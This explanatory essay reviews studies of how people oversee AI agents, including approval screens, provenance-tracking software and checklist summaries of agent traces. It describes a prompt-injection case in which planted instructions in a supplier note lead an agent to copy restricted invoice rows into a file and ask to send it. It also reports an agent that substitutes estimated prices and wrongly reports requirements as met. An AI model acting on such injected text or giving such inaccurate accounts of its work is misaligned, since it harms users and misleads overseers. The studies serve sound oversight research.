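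The benefits may also be smaller when a system carries out whole procedures, as agents do. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant automation. Showing operators what the automation was doing helped in the two experiments on individual components, but not in the third, where it ran entire procedures.

In all these experiments, the fuller screens contained more facts. The results can't show whether arranging the same facts differently would help.

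### The invoice file

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested approval screens that arrange the same facts differently in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and after reading it the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the details the user told the agent not to send.

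Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens:

- The plain prompt had a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact contents of the command.
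- The full log added the user's original instructions and every earlier event, in order of time.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger had the same facts as the full log but arranged them around the consequence of approving.

The ledger quoted the user's restriction at the top and showed the file's history beside the pending action. A short statement just above the buttons summarized the history and the action together. In the invoice case, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. Reviewers could open the events the statement was based on, but they had to judge for themselves whether the action broke the user's restriction.

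Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
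| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points, from 39 of 120 to 29, between the log and the ledger, which showed the same facts joined together. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences such as task type and length, the gap between the log and the ledger was −7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8 (given the data and the statistical model, the true difference has a 95% chance of being in that range). The ledger may therefore have prevented many unsafe approvals or made no difference.

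Reviewers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with each fuller screen, so some of the drop in unsafe approvals could come from general caution. But they also became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. The d′ calculated from the pooled rates, the same measure used in the combat experiments, was 1.26 for the plain prompt, 1.60 for the log and 1.77 for the ledger.

Half the requests in this study were unsafe, far more than an engineer would see. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and that people approve them at the same rates as in the study. People using the ledger would then stop about 0.8 more unsafe requests than people using the log, and refuse about 17 more legitimate ones. If each harm counts as a loss of 100 and each refusal of a legitimate request as a loss of 5, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel out. People who rarely see an unsafe request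 would probably also read the screen less carefully.

The ledger was faster than the log but took twice as long as the plain prompt. At the median times, an engineer with forty requests would need about 22 minutes with the ledger, 26 with the log and 11 with the plain prompt.

Hossain and colleagues also conclude from the lower Brier score that reviewers' confidence was better calibrated with the ledger. This is weak evidence, because the Brier score also improves when people answer correctly more often, as they did here.

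The ledger showed no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either the log or the ledger. A single statement may leave out too much when data have passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing each step of the derivation instead.

### When the evidence is missing

The ledger's statements come from separate software that records the agent's actions and ignores the agent's own account of them. When the agent writes a new file, this software treats it as possibly containing material from every source the agent used to make it. This can make harmless files look suspect, but the record still tracks sensitive data after the agent copies them.

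The software then classifies the pending action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when the record is too incomplete to trace where the data came from. Hossain and colleagues keep "unknown" apart from "violation" so that missing evidence isn't treated as a sign of safety or as proof of a breach.

The engineer should refuse to approve a violation, but for an unknown she should look for the missing record. If a developer put both on one scale of danger, an unknown might appear only as 50%, and she wouldn't see that another log file could settle it.

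In a test without human reviewers, this software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. Among 120 harmless actions, it flagged 5 and returned "unknown" for 2. When it blocked every action it had flagged or marked "unknown", two small open models carried out unsafe actions in 6 and 7 of 120 runs, down from 52 and 58. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks.

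Blocking every unknown did much more damage when part of the record was missing, as it often would be in practice, with only 76.7% of legitimate tasks succeeding. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person, with a note listing the missing evidence.

Without the user's own restriction, the software caught only 38% of cumulative violations instead of 86%, and its false alerts tripled. A general warning about sensitive actions would not have adequately replaced that restriction.

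### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports less encouraging results with a different kind of summary. Its three studies tested how well people could find errors in the trace of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. The trace is the agent's record of plans, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

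In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work as they normally would. One task was to find how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it used an estimate, and only three participants noticed.

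The second study compared three kinds of summary of a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text that linked to its sources, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still carry out a step incorrectly.

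For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant unknown. Each participant judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
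|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer rejections of right answers. Participants found errors faster with the checklist, but they were also more confident when they missed one. With so few people, the difference in time could be due to chance, and the range of uncertainty for the difference in confidence only just excludes zero.

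The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. One participant said a tick looked like 100% confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

A high correctness score from an agent that has misread a file could have the same effect.

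### A user who changes his mind

In the first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that participants' idea of a correct result changed as they worked. Some added items to a food order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format after seeing the output. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that was probably good enough.

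Participants also interpreted the same question differently. The aquarium's price varied from day to day, and one participant wanted the agent to use the average price, another the highest price and a third the weekend price. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents could get a different price.

This makes a score for user benefit harder to define than one for correctness. Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance of user benefit to each of 100 deletions. When it asks the users beforehand, 80 want the deletion, but 15 of them change their minds after seeing the list of records. The score is well calibrated against what users first wanted, but 15 percentage points too high against what they wanted after seeing the list. A developer has to choose which of these outcomes the score should predict before she can test it.

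The informed answer matters more when an action is irreversible. The agent should show the user a sample of the records before deleting them and revise its estimate after he replies. It could also list the assumptions behind the estimate, such as "no one needs these records for the annual report", and let him correct them. Several participants in the Microsoft studies asked for this kind of control. A score for user benefit may be out of date even if nothing in the database has changed.

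### Evidence and verdicts

The ledger and the checklist both save people from reading all of a long record. The ledger's statement connects facts and leaves the reader to compare the result with the user's restriction. A green tick on the checklist means someone has already made that comparison, so a reader can accept the tick without looking at the requirement or the evidence.

This may explain why comprehension was higher with the ledger, while the checklist mainly increased confidence. The two experiments can't confirm it, though, because they used different participants and tasks, and the ledger's statements were all accurate while some of the checklist's ticks were wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken statement in the ledger could cause the same over-reliance, and they propose testing whether reviewers notice deliberate mistakes.

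Component scores are closer to the ticks than to the ledger's statement, because a score such as "85% safe" is still a conclusion about the evidence, though a more precise one than a tick. A fact such as "the billing system read this table yesterday" gives the engineer something she can check.

### Testing scores against a summary

None of these experiments compared showing people separate scores for safety, correctness and user benefit with showing them one summary for the same decisions. Hossain and colleagues come closest, because their log and ledger contained the same facts, but neither screen had scores. In the vehicle experiments, the screens contained different amounts of information.

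*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides up the permission instead of the score. Before an agent emails a report, the user can limit which files it may attach and who may receive them, whereas an ordinary prompt offers only "allow once" or "always allow". In a study with 16 people, participants gave limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones with ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred the new system. Participants were willing to make separate choices, but the study doesn't show whether a summary of the risks would have led to better ones.

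A direct test would give four groups the same commands, with known outcomes. One group would see three component scores, the second the expected loss, the third the expected loss with the component scores underneath, and the fourth no scores. Some commands would have to fail in only one dimension, and some scores should be wrong to test whether people still check them. Researchers should compare the total loss from each group's decisions, not which screen people prefer.

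Such a test would need about 455 decisions about unsafe requests for each screen, compared with 120 in the ledger study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one between the log and the ledger. With six unsafe requests per person, this means at least 76 people per screen, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If only 1% of requests were unsafe, each person would have to review about 600 requests to see six unsafe ones. At the ledger's median of 33 seconds per request, that would take about five and a half hours.
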